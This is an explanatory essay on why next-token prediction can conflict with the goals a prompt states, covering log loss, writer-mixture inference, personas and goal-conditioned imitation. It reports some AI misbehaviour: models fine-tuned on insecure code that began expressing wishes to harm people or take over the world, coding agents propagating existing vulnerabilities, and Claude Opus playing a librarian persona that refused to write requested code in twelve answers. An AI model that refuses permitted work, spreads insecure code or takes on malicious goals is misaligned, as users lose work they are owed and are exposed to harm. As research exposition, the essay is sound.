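# Why the objective of next-token prediction can conflict with the goals a prompt asks a language model to pursue

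## What next-token prediction trains and what a prompt adds

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a piece of text. Developers build one by running a neural network over an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, and adjusting it to give high probability to whatever comes next. This training is called next-token prediction, and a model with no other training is called a base model. People use the model by writing a prompt, which usually asks for something, such as a proof, a joke or a letter that gets a refund. Next-token prediction doesn't measure whether the proof is valid or the letter gets the refund. The method works as well as it does because the probable text is very often the text the prompt asks for, but the objective and the prompt conflict when the two texts differ.

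### Text as a product of probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Token boundaries don't have to follow spelling or syllables, so a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

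$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of opening with "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities (a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten them first), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit, and no step in it evaluates the finished text.

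The problems that follow depend on which distribution the training aims at, not on the one-token-at-a-time procedure, whose formula involves no approximation. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the formula can express any distribution over texts, including one that contains only brilliant essays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

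### What log loss rewards

At each position in a training text, the model receives the actual preceding text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 nats for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 nats for one given 0.01. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, these penalties add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole text.

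Suppose that after some passage 70% of texts continue with A and 30% with B. If the model gives A the probability $q$, its expected loss is

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

| Probability given to A | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |
| 1 | infinite |

The derivative is zero at $q=0.7$. Raising $q$ further increases the expected loss, because the added loss when B occurs outweighs the reduction when A occurs. If the model gives B zero probability, its loss is infinite the first time B occurs.

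A forecaster who earns a point for each correct guess should always guess A, and will be right 70% of the time. Text sampled from the 70/30 distribution matches a new document only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$). Yet the expected log loss is lower for the 70/30 distribution than for certainty about A.

The calculation is the same if A is a common misconception and B the truth, or if A is a cliché and B a good line, because it depends only on how often each occurs. Replacing the logarithmic score with another strictly proper score would still train the model to match frequencies, because all such scores have the same optimum. A score is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities is the only way to get the best expected result. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) covers several alternatives to the logarithmic score, such as the Brier score, which is based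 on squared errors.

For short passages, "frequency" can be taken literally. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) uses the example of the prefix "The United", which occurs many times in a corpus with different words after it. Once training has converged, the probability the model gives each of those words should equal the share of the prefix's occurrences that the word follows. A prompt of two hundred words has probably never occurred before, so the model has to generalise from related text, and its probabilities estimate how documents of that sort continue.

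Kalai and colleagues give an example of how this can lead to errors even when every document in the corpus is accurate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has in effect memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, they argue, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of the text. They also explain why, in practice, training tends to match the model's probabilities to the frequencies in the text. If a model gave some group of texts too much probability in total, scaling that group down would lower the loss, and any network flexible enough to make this simple correction will tend to make it.

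Real models fall short of optimal prediction, sometimes by a lot. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small puzzle in which several paths radiate from a starting point and the model must write out the one that leads to a named destination. In training, the model sees the correct route so far, so it can find every later step by looking up the next link. Only the choice of path at the start requires looking ahead, and training gives little usable signal about it. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Looking beyond the next token* that ordinary next-token training reached 50% accuracy on this puzzle with two paths, 20% with five and 5% with twenty, the same as picking a path at random. Inserting pieces of the later route into the training text raised all three to 100%. This weakness is a failure to predict well, so it is separate from the conflict with prompts, which would remain even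 in a model that predicted perfectly.

### A prompt is earlier text

A base model treats a prompt as the beginning of a document. The prompt narrows the texts the model might produce to those that start with it, without changing their relative probabilities. For example, the texts that start with "Once upon a time" are mostly stories. The prompt also contains hints about what kind of writer, or persona, is writing.

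An instruction enters in the same way. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They wrote the aim of a general system as $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$ and observed that language can express the task, the input and the output as one sequence of symbols. For example, a translation exercise can be written as the words "translate to french", followed by an English text and then a French text. They trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents, some of which happened to contain a phrase in one language with its translation beside it. Such a model obeys a request to translate because translations tend to follow that kind of wording. The text is its only input, so a user has no separate place to specify a goal.

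One test of GPT-2 shows the difference between continuing a text plausibly and doing the task. The model had to supply the last word of a sentence, given a long passage leading up to it, and got 52.66% right. Most of its wrong answers were valid continuations of the sentence but could not have ended it. The test required a final word, but nothing in the text stated that requirement. When the researchers added a crude filter that excluded very common words, accuracy rose to 63.24%.

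Stating the requirement in the prompt doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's next and much larger base model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. It replied with three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. When asked what a variable in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. (They picked these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.) The replies are reasonable predictions, since story assignments do come in lists and questions about code do appear in quizzes. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern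 if this was text on a random webpage." A better predictor would not automatically avoid this problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the possibility that a model faithfully predicting the internet would predict that a prompt most likely comes from a database of prompts, and continue it as part of that database.

Carefully selecting training text does not remove the conflict between predicting text and answering a question. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, note that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistake. A base model given a multiple-choice question may therefore continue with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. This continuation accurately imitates a good textbook but does not help a user who wanted the answer.

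Because a prompt works as evidence about the document, the best prompt for a task may not look like the task. Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied this with predictors of coin tosses. Suppose half the coins in training land heads 20% of the time and the other half 70%, and a user wants output with 70% heads. The natural prompt is a sample with seven heads and three tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is the 20% one is then about three in a thousand. After ten heads in a row, it is about four in a million, so ten heads is the better prompt, even though the user doesn't want output that is all heads. It would be a bad prompt if the predictor treated it as a command to copy the proportion shown. Wenliang and colleagues stress that coin tosses are very different from English, but the logic of conditioning is the same.

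A base model's response to an instruction therefore depends on what followed instructions in its training data, which developers can change. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning ordinary documents into instructions paired with answers, about three per document, and training models of 1.8 billion parameters on the result with plain next-token prediction. For such a model, an answer is the most likely text to follow an instruction. The GPT-3 anecdotes therefore don't establish how all base models behave, and newer ones may well comply more often. When they do, they are still predicting likely text, as GPT-3 was when it wrote more assignments.

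### Objective, goal and behaviour

Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the training objective, the goal stated in the prompt and the behaviour of the output. The objective is to minimise log loss on a corpus, and it is fixed before the user writes a prompt. The goal is a property the user wants the output to have, or an effect the user wants it to produce. The behaviour is what the sampled text actually does when someone reads it, runs it or acts on it.

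*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) uses the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between capturing the statistics of language and fulfilling a user's goal. A model can still behave well despite this mismatch. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a model that sees "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest accurately, the model needs a working grasp of multiplication, so its text does what the user wants even though correctness is not part of the objective. Chan and colleagues call such good reasoning "purely incidental" to the objective, which seems a little strong. Where nearly all the worked solutions in a corpus are right, training a model to predict them in effect trains it to be right. But this effect depends on how consistently the corpus is right, and it disappears wherever the usual text differs from the text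 the user wants.

Almost nobody outside research now uses a base model directly. Developers train deployed assistants further on demonstrations of good answers, human preferences and checkable rewards, a stage called post-training. In the early version that Ouyang and colleagues describe, training began with demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and then used comparisons between outputs. The demonstration stage still uses next-token prediction, but on text where a helpful reply always follows the request. The later reward training changes the objective itself. Human raters preferred the answers of their post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. How much of the conflict post-training removes is a separate question, and the conflict is easiest to see in the base model.

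If a language model treats the request "write an essay that will change the reader's mind" as a prediction task, it predicts the text that tends to follow those words. That might be a word limit and a due date if the request is on a teacher's assignment sheet, another exercise if it is in a list, or an essay if a student has answered it. If the continuation is an essay, it will resemble the essays people write in response to such requests. Most of those presumably don't change their readers' minds, and the documents seldom record whether they did.

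Read as a goal, the same sentence asks for a choice among essays according to what they do to a reader. With $r$ for the request, $e$ for an essay and $\Delta(e)$ for how far the essay moves the reader's opinion, the two readings are

$$e\sim p(e\mid r)\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{*}=\arg\max_{e}\ \mathbb{E}[\Delta(e)]$$

The left-hand expression draws an essay from the learned distribution. The right-hand one picks the essay with the largest expected effect on a reader, who does not appear in the left-hand expression. Human writers tend to work as the right-hand expression describes, since they typically know their goal before they settle on the wording, as Thankaraj and colleagues observe. Their text contains traces of that planning, and a predictor can reproduce those traces to the extent that they are common.

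As in the 70/30 example, suppose 70% of the essays that follow this request list arguments for the writer's side, while 30% begin by conceding the reader's best point and change twice as many minds. Someone trying to change minds would always write the second kind, but an ideal predictor would write it only 30% of the time. If only 3% of the essays began with a concession, the predictor would write that kind 3% of the time, however well it worked.

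## How a prompt changes the writer a model imitates

The 3% in that example is a share of everyone who answers such a request. The rest of the prompt can raise or lower it, because wording is evidence about who is writing. If the request appears on a debating coach's handout, the people answering it are probably more practised, and more of them may open with a concession. A debater and a bored student will continue the same page differently, so a base model has to track who is likely to be writing to predict well.

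### A mixture of writers

Write $x$ for the prompt, $c$ for a continuation and $w$ for a possible writer. The probability of the continuation is then

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{w}p(w\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,w)$$

The first factor is the probability that writer $w$ produced the prompt, and the second is the probability that this writer would continue it with $c$. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with an integral in place of the sum. Its "writer" is a person with a particular set of emotions, beliefs and goals, so the same person in two moods counts as two writers. The formula is the law of total probability, so it holds for any text produced by writers, and it doesn't imply that a neural network stores a list of them.

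Suppose 80% of the programmers behind a body of code are careful and 20% are careless. A certain kind of bug turns up in 5% of the careful programmers' files and 50% of the careless ones'. A user's prompt contains the bug. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{careless}\mid\text{bug})=\frac{0.2\times 0.5}{0.2\times 0.5+0.8\times 0.05}=\frac{0.10}{0.14}\approx 0.71$$

Suppose also that careful programmers continue with good code 95% of the time and careless ones 60% of the time, regardless of the code so far. Without information about the writer, the chance of good code is $0.8\times 0.95+0.2\times 0.6=0.88$. With the bug in the prompt, the chance falls to $0.29\times 0.95+0.71\times 0.6=0.70$. The table adds two more cases.

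| What the prompt shows | Probability of a careless writer | Chance of good code next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 20% | 88% |
| Code without the bug | 12% | 91% |
| Code with the bug | 71% | 70% |
| Code with two such bugs, independent of each other | 96% | 61% |

Most people who paste in buggy code want good code back, and often want it more than people whose code was already fine. The formula has no term for that wish, and a comment such as "write correct code" only adds evidence about the writer. If careful programmers write such comments twice as often as careless ones, the probability of a careless writer falls from 71% to 56%, and the chance of good code rises to 76%. If both kinds write them equally often, the comment changes neither probability. If the comments come mostly from people who are having trouble with their code, adding one lowers the chance of good code.

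The model's own output then becomes further evidence about the writer. In the one-bug case, if the first piece of generated code is bad, the probability of a careless writer rises from 71% to 95%. If it is good, the probability drops to 61%. A base model conditions on its own text the same way as on the user's, so an unlucky sample early in a file can lower the quality of everything after it.

### What happened when researchers planted bugs

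OpenAI gave Codex, a language model with extra training on computer code, prompts that contained subtle bugs along with an instruction to write correct code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that Codex produced buggier code after these prompts than after high-quality ones. Because the same model did better when the examples were good, the researchers concluded that it was capable of better code than it had produced after the buggy prompts.

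A more mundane explanation is that strange input might simply make the model perform worse. The researchers considered this but thought it unlikely to matter much, because they had chosen bugs that are common in public code, such as a loop that runs one step too long or a single mistyped character. That seems reasonable, though it relies on what the training data probably contained rather than on a direct test.

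The effect of model size is harder to explain as confusion. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which discusses the same experiments, larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, including after buggy prompts, but the gap between buggy and clean prompts widened as the models grew. The mixture formula predicts something like this. A weak predictor can't distinguish careful code from careless code, so it continues both in much the same way. A strong predictor can, so the quality of its code depends more on the quality of the code in the prompt.

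Five years after Codex, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines the same question in current coding agents, which explore a repository, choose existing code to follow and then write a new feature over many steps. The researchers build versions of a repository that differ only in whether the related code is secure. They define the context-security gap as the resulting difference in how often the agent's new code is secure. This gap could arise even if the agent isn't imitating a careless writer. Developers usually want new code to follow existing conventions, and an agent that copies a local pattern for that reason will also copy its security hole.

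### Models as simulators of writers

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested whether a network computes anything like $p(w\mid x)$, using an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its writers believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no labels showing who wrote what.

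The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the network's articles were mostly coherent. About 31% of them fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% could only have come from someone who believed both sets. Halfway through an article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent authors because that helped it predict the next statement.

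Andreas reviews a similar result with real text, a 2017 experiment in which a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted positive and negative ratings with 92% accuracy. When the experimenters set the unit's value high or low, the network generated favourable or hostile reviews. Andreas cautions that such findings cover only small parts of what a writer believes or wants, and that models often fail to keep even those consistent.

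On this view, asking what a base model believes makes little sense, since it will write as an A author one time and a B author the next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, which can have beliefs and goals even if the underlying model has none. The paper also adopts a description that had circulated online since 2022, in which the model is a simulator and the characters are its "simulacra".

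Their best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who is asked to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier answers. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then has the program regenerate the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. No object was ever fixed, and Shanahan and colleagues argue that the character isn't fixed either: the conversation gradually narrows a range of possible characters. (A model that first noted an object in hidden reasoning would avoid the problem, as they point out.)

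*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a forum post, argues that "simulation" is the wrong word for this. Its example is a prompt that reads like the opening of a news story, in which the American senator John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub. An OpenAI model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical newspaper The Onion, but it presumably could not tell which of the paper's writers was responsible, or in what year. Its predictions therefore cover a range of people and circumstances, while "simulating a character" suggests a single one. In the comments, a defender of the term replied that it had always meant a range that narrows as the text goes on. Shanahan and colleagues also use it that way, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about language.

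When a model assigns a 71% chance to a careless programmer, it averages the probabilities for the different kinds of writer, but each sample then drifts towards one kind, as the articles in Andreas's encyclopedia did. A user who tries the same prompt three times may therefore get two sloppy answers and one excellent one, rather than moderately careless code every time.

The post's other, stronger objection is that a model can predict well and still generate badly. Suppose we change a good model so that it gives 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in its training text. Its log loss gets worse by only $-\ln 0.99\approx 0.01$ nats per token. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens will contain that token with probability $1-0.99^{1000}\approx 0.99996$, and we can't predict what the model will do afterwards, because no training document tests it. A perfect predictor wouldn't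 have this problem, since its samples would match the training distribution exactly. But every real model is imperfect, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that a long generated text will read like any writer's work. The post mentions that this might explain the repetitive loops that models fall into.

Predicting a writer doesn't always take the same skill as being one. The same post gives the hypothetical example of documents that begin with a cryptographic hash of the random passage that follows. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text and extremely hard to reverse. The writer picks the passage and then computes its hash, but the predictor sees only the hash and would have to reverse it to know what comes next. Similarly, a reporter types the final score after watching the match, while a model has to forecast it from the first paragraph. Prediction could therefore reward abilities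 beyond those of the people who wrote the corpus, and a network that predicts people well may work very differently from them inside.

The user doesn't automatically benefit from that extra ability. *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, another forum post, argues that a vastly superhuman predictor would still write text that "stumbles around human-style" if the likely writer were an ordinary person. On this account, goals belong to the character, and the predictor doesn't correct the character's mistakes even when it could. A commenter disputed the part about goals, arguing that choosing a strong chess move takes something like planning inside the network, and that the training loss does little to determine what such a planner would aim at. Neither side has much direct evidence about future systems. But for a base model given ordinary text, the claim that it would write no better than the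 likely writer follows from log loss, which penalizes predicting better text than that writer would produce.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues propose a "persona selection model" of deployed assistants. In their account, a network learns to simulate many kinds of people, fictional characters and AI systems during next-token prediction. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They don't claim the idea is new, and they cite Andreas, as well as Shanahan and colleagues, among its sources.

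Marks and colleagues predict that training an assistant to give a certain reply to a certain request will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who would reply that way. This would explain an odd result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple coding requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Someone who slips security holes into code unasked is probably malicious, so on this account the training shifted the Assistant towards malicious characters. When the training requests asked for insecure code outright, the broader change didn't appear. The code was essentially the same, but writing it on request is little evidence of a person's character. The inference is the same as in the bug example, but here it changes the network's weights and so persists into every later conversation.

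Claude models sometimes still behave like the original predictor, but some of their behavior is harder to explain that way. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 did not write a poem. It treated the words as a line in a programmer's notebook file and completed the file's metadata, which is ordinary prediction. But Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a dice problem, which the Assistant prefers, and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model it was built from treated the two sides of the coin about equally.

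The result of a coin flip doesn't depend on what the Assistant prefers, so those preferences shouldn't affect how a pure predictor of the user's text predicts the result. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes, including the user's text. They also take seriously the possibility that the network has acquired preferences of its own, and they say they are unsure how complete their account is.

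### A librarian asked to write code

If a model plays whatever character the prompt describes, a character who can't do a task should make the model worse at it. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) found this almost by accident in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, which tested whether the popular opening "you are a senior software engineer" improves code. They compared a condition with no persona to three biographies of several paragraphs each. Maya is a thorough engineer who likes structure, and Ron is a minimalist from the start-up world. Linnea, the control, is a research librarian whose biography was about as long as the others but had nothing to do with engineering. None of the biographies gave instructions about how to write code.

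Each condition used twelve tasks in Python and TypeScript, which involved repairing faulty code, tidying tangled code or writing new code to a specification. Every request ended by instructing the model to provide the code as a complete block. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 attempted each task five times per condition, for a total of 480 completions. Correctness was the share of automatic tests that the code passed, and an answer without code scored zero.

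| Persona | Opus 4.8: correctness | Opus 4.8: length of answer | GPT-5.5: correctness | GPT-5.5: length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | – | 0.97 | – |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 0.87 | +16% | 0.96 | −3% |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 0.90 | −30% | 0.96 | −25% |
| Linnea, librarian | 0.67 | −20% | 0.95 | −9% |

As Linnea, Opus pointed out in 55 of 60 answers that it was a librarian and not a software developer, usually at the start. Twelve of the 60 answers contained no code. One of these began, "I think you've got the wrong Linnea, or at least the wrong desk." GPT-5.5 was given the same biography and wrote the code without disclaimers in its 59 usable answers.

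The refusals explain most of the drop. Opus gave 48 answers with code, and dividing its total score among them gives an average of about 0.84. So

$$0.67\approx\underbrace{0.80}_{\text{share with code}}\times\underbrace{0.84}_{\text{score when there is code}}$$

Salomon and colleagues also report that answers with a disclaimer scored 0.65 on average, against 0.87 for the five without one. Most of this gap comes from the twelve refusals, all of which carried disclaimers. Without the refusals, the answers with disclaimers average about 0.83. With only five answers in the other group, the remaining difference of 0.04 is very weak evidence that disclaimers go with worse code. All the refusals came from three of the four tasks that asked for code written from scratch. Opus as Linnea would repair or tidy somebody else's program but often wouldn't write a new one, which is perhaps how an obliging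 librarian would behave.

The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, except those about disclaimers and refusals. They defined those counts after reading the answers, so that part of the study is exploratory. Their registered test found that personas affect the two models' output length differently. The effect on correctness also differed between the models, and this difference was highly significant in the same analysis. It was not significant in a stricter analysis that treats the twelve tasks, rather than the individual answers, as the independent units ($p=0.116$). In that stricter analysis, the length result only just passed its threshold when measured in tokens. It remained strong when measured in characters, but the researchers made characters their main measure after the fact. One of the tasks also leaked hints about its hidden tests, equally in all conditions.

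Even with these limitations, the difference between 55 disclaimers and zero doesn't look like chance. But the study covers only one librarian and two models, so it is weak evidence about models or professions in general.

Both models had been through post-training, so the result isn't a clean test of next-token prediction either. In terms of the formula, Opus behaved as though the biography had settled who was writing, and GPT-5.5 as though the writer was a coding assistant regardless of the biography. Salomon and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including more training in role play or a stronger tendency to treat a persona as an instruction, but their data can't distinguish between them. Still, the two parts of the prompt called for different text. A faithful imitation of Linnea would apologise and suggest a good book on data structures, while the user had asked for code.

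### How far a persona's effect carries

A persona that works on one model may not work on the next, as GPT-5.5 showed. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, examined this on a larger scale with seven families of small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters). They changed one attribute of a persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and recorded how far the model's preference between answers A and B moved. For a question $q$ and two personas $P_1$ and $P_2$ that differ only in that attribute, the effect is

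$$d=\ln\frac{p(A\mid q,P_1)}{p(B\mid q,P_1)}-\ln\frac{p(A\mid q,P_2)}{p(B\mid q,P_2)}$$

They did this for 57 attributes, on questions about opinions, decisions and social judgements. They then compared each base model with its post-trained version.

After post-training, the average effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, depending on the model family. In the OLMo-3 family, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of the persona's gender shrank in all three kinds of task. Patterns like these helped predict the same model's answers to new questions. The evidence for this was solid in two of the seven families and strongest in OLMo-3.

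The patterns mostly failed to transfer between families. Zhou and colleagues took the pattern from one family, adjusted its overall strength to suit another, and compared it with multiplying all of the second family's effects by a single number. The borrowed pattern did worse in 40 of 42 pairings, and significantly worse in 29. Adding another adjustable parameter removed the significant losses but brought no significant gain. Even within a family, rewording the persona prompt made the old pattern less accurate than one relearned from the new wording, and this held in all six families tested. When only the worked examples in the prompt changed, relearning often brought no such improvement.

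Rewording a persona doesn't change what the prompt asks for, but it may change the evidence about who is writing. "You are a cautious retiree" and a questionnaire entry listing age and risk tolerance describe the same person, but they come from different kinds of document, written by different people. This could explain the result, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause and tested only small models.

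A short description also leaves most of a person unspecified, as Kang and colleagues point out. If a prompt gives only an age, a country and a job, two runs may produce people with incompatible tastes and histories. The prompt describes a large group and each run draws a different member, so the inconsistency isn't a mistake by the model. To get the same person in each run, Kang and colleagues recommend using long life stories or samples of a particular person's conversation.

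They also think that assistants are the wrong tool for imitating people, because post-training gives a model one voice that depends much less on context. In their comparison of base and post-trained versions of the same models, real human replies were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own output. To the post-trained models, their own output was very predictable and human replies were markedly less so.

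### Style and ability

Opening a prompt with "you are a senior software engineer" changes a model's style more reliably than its ability. Ron's biography made both models write less, and Maya's made Opus write more, but neither persona led to more passed tests than using no persona. The change in style is itself slightly doubtful evidence, because Ron's biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', and that detail may have prompted the models to write less. The study couldn't have shown much improvement in ability, because both models already passed more than nine tests in ten without a persona. Salomon and colleagues also cite work by Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) in which expert personas improved alignment but reduced accuracy. This would be expected if a persona can supply an expert's manner more easily than an expert's knowledge.

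A persona sometimes raises the number of right answers. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, models answered about 38% of them truthfully. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure was 58%, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20%. The prompts contained no facts about the test questions, so the models must already have had the information for the extra correct answers but given the popular answers under the ordinary prompt. Marks and colleagues similarly say that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because such code isn't always the most probable.

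A persona cannot give a model knowledge it lacks. Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. Without web access, it will say that France are the reigning champions, however knowledgeable the character it is playing. A persona can also conceal knowledge the model has. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the assistant to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, the network might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be sincere in saying "I don't know", even though the network still contains the results.

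A wrong answer can therefore come from the character or from the network, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which. Marks and colleagues compare it to a character in a novel who says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the boiling point. With a language model, one can investigate by changing the prompt. Codex wrote better code after clean examples, so the extra bugs it wrote after buggy examples didn't come from a lack of ability. Failure under every prompt tried is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt may exist. For example, anyone who had tested the models on TruthfulQA with only the ordinary prompt would have concluded that they knew 38% of the answers.

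## Why imitating successful agents differs from choosing what succeeds

A prompt can describe how things turned out as well as who is writing. A chess record may give the result above the moves, and a forum answer may carry a note that it solved the problem. A user who wants winning moves for White could write at the top of a record that White won, then let a base model continue. This is goal-conditioning, in which a model predicts what an agent did given that the agent reached a stated goal. It often improves the output, but doing what successful people did isn't always a good way to succeed, even if the model predicts their actions perfectly.

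### Lottery winners

The forum post *Goal-Direction for Simulated Agents* gives the example of a thousand agents that each try to turn $1,000 into $10,000. Five find a small but consistent error in the market, invest carefully and succeed. The other 995 spend everything on lottery tickets, and 45 win while 950 go broke. A perfect predictor has learned from all thousand agents.

| | Careful investment | Lottery tickets |
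|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 995 |
| Successes | 5 | 45 |
| p(action) | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| p(action given success) | 10% | 90% |
| p(success given action) | 100% | 4.5% |

An agent who made $10,000 probably bought lottery tickets, which account for 45 of the 50 successes, so the predictor is correct to give that answer when we ask what such an agent did. But careful investment is the action with the best chance of making $10,000. An imitator that draws its action from the successful agents succeeds about 14% of the time ($0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.045$). Conditioning on success helps, since the whole population succeeds only 5% of the time, but careful investment would have worked every time.

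Bayes' rule connects the two questions. For an action $a$,

$$p(\text{success}\mid a)=p(\text{success})\,\frac{p(a\mid\text{success})}{p(a)}$$

Since $p(\text{success})$ is 5% for every action, dividing $p(a\mid\text{success})$ by $p(a)$ ranks the actions correctly. The ratio is $0.10/0.005=20$ for investment and $0.90/0.995\approx 0.90$ for tickets. This takes only two queries, one with the goal in the prompt and one without. In practice, a small error in the probability of a very rare action can change its ratio enormously. In the post's test of the method on GPT-2, which used an exercise about writing the alphabet, the tokens with the highest ratios were mostly junk.

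### When success depends on luck

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, have built systems based on goal-conditioning, such as the Decision Transformer (2021). This network is much like a language model, but it learns to predict the next action in recorded runs of a game or a robot. Its input includes the reward still to come in the run. To use it, one enters a high reward and carries out the action it predicts.

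With unlimited data, as Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues showed in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), such a network learns to act according to

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(g\mid s,a)}{P(g\mid s)}$$

Here $\beta(a\mid s)$ is how often the recorded agents took action $a$ in situation $s$, and $g$ is the total reward the user requests. The recorded agents' habits remain a factor in the formula, just as the popularity of lottery tickets did.

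Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the imitator's average reward can fall short of the requested one. The shortfall is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance at each step that the environment departs from its usual response, $\alpha$ is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested reward, and $H$ is the number of steps. (The theorem also requires the user to lower the request as rewards come in.) If nothing in the environment is random, and some recorded runs earned the best possible reward, then requesting that reward produces optimal behaviour. Without luck, a sequence of actions that worked once will work again.

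Even slight randomness in outcomes can make imitating successful agents much less successful than choosing the best action. Suppose 5% of agents take an action that works 95% of the time, and the other 95% take an action that works 5% of the time. Each action then accounts for the same number of successes, so an imitator of the successful agents picks each action half the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, while always taking the first action would succeed 95% of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use this example to show that choosing a different target reward doesn't always help, since the only possible rewards here are 0 and 1.

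Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested a trained Decision Transformer on a similar problem in *You Can't Count on Luck*. The recorded agents chose equally often among three actions. One always gave a reward of 1, and another sometimes gave 1 but averaged −2.5. A third of the runs that ended with a reward of 1 had used this second action, so imitating those runs perfectly gives an average reward of −0.17. The trained network's best average was −0.02, although always choosing the first action would have given 1.0. The network also fell short in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent (0.80 out of a possible 1.0) and in the puzzle game 2048 (0.57).

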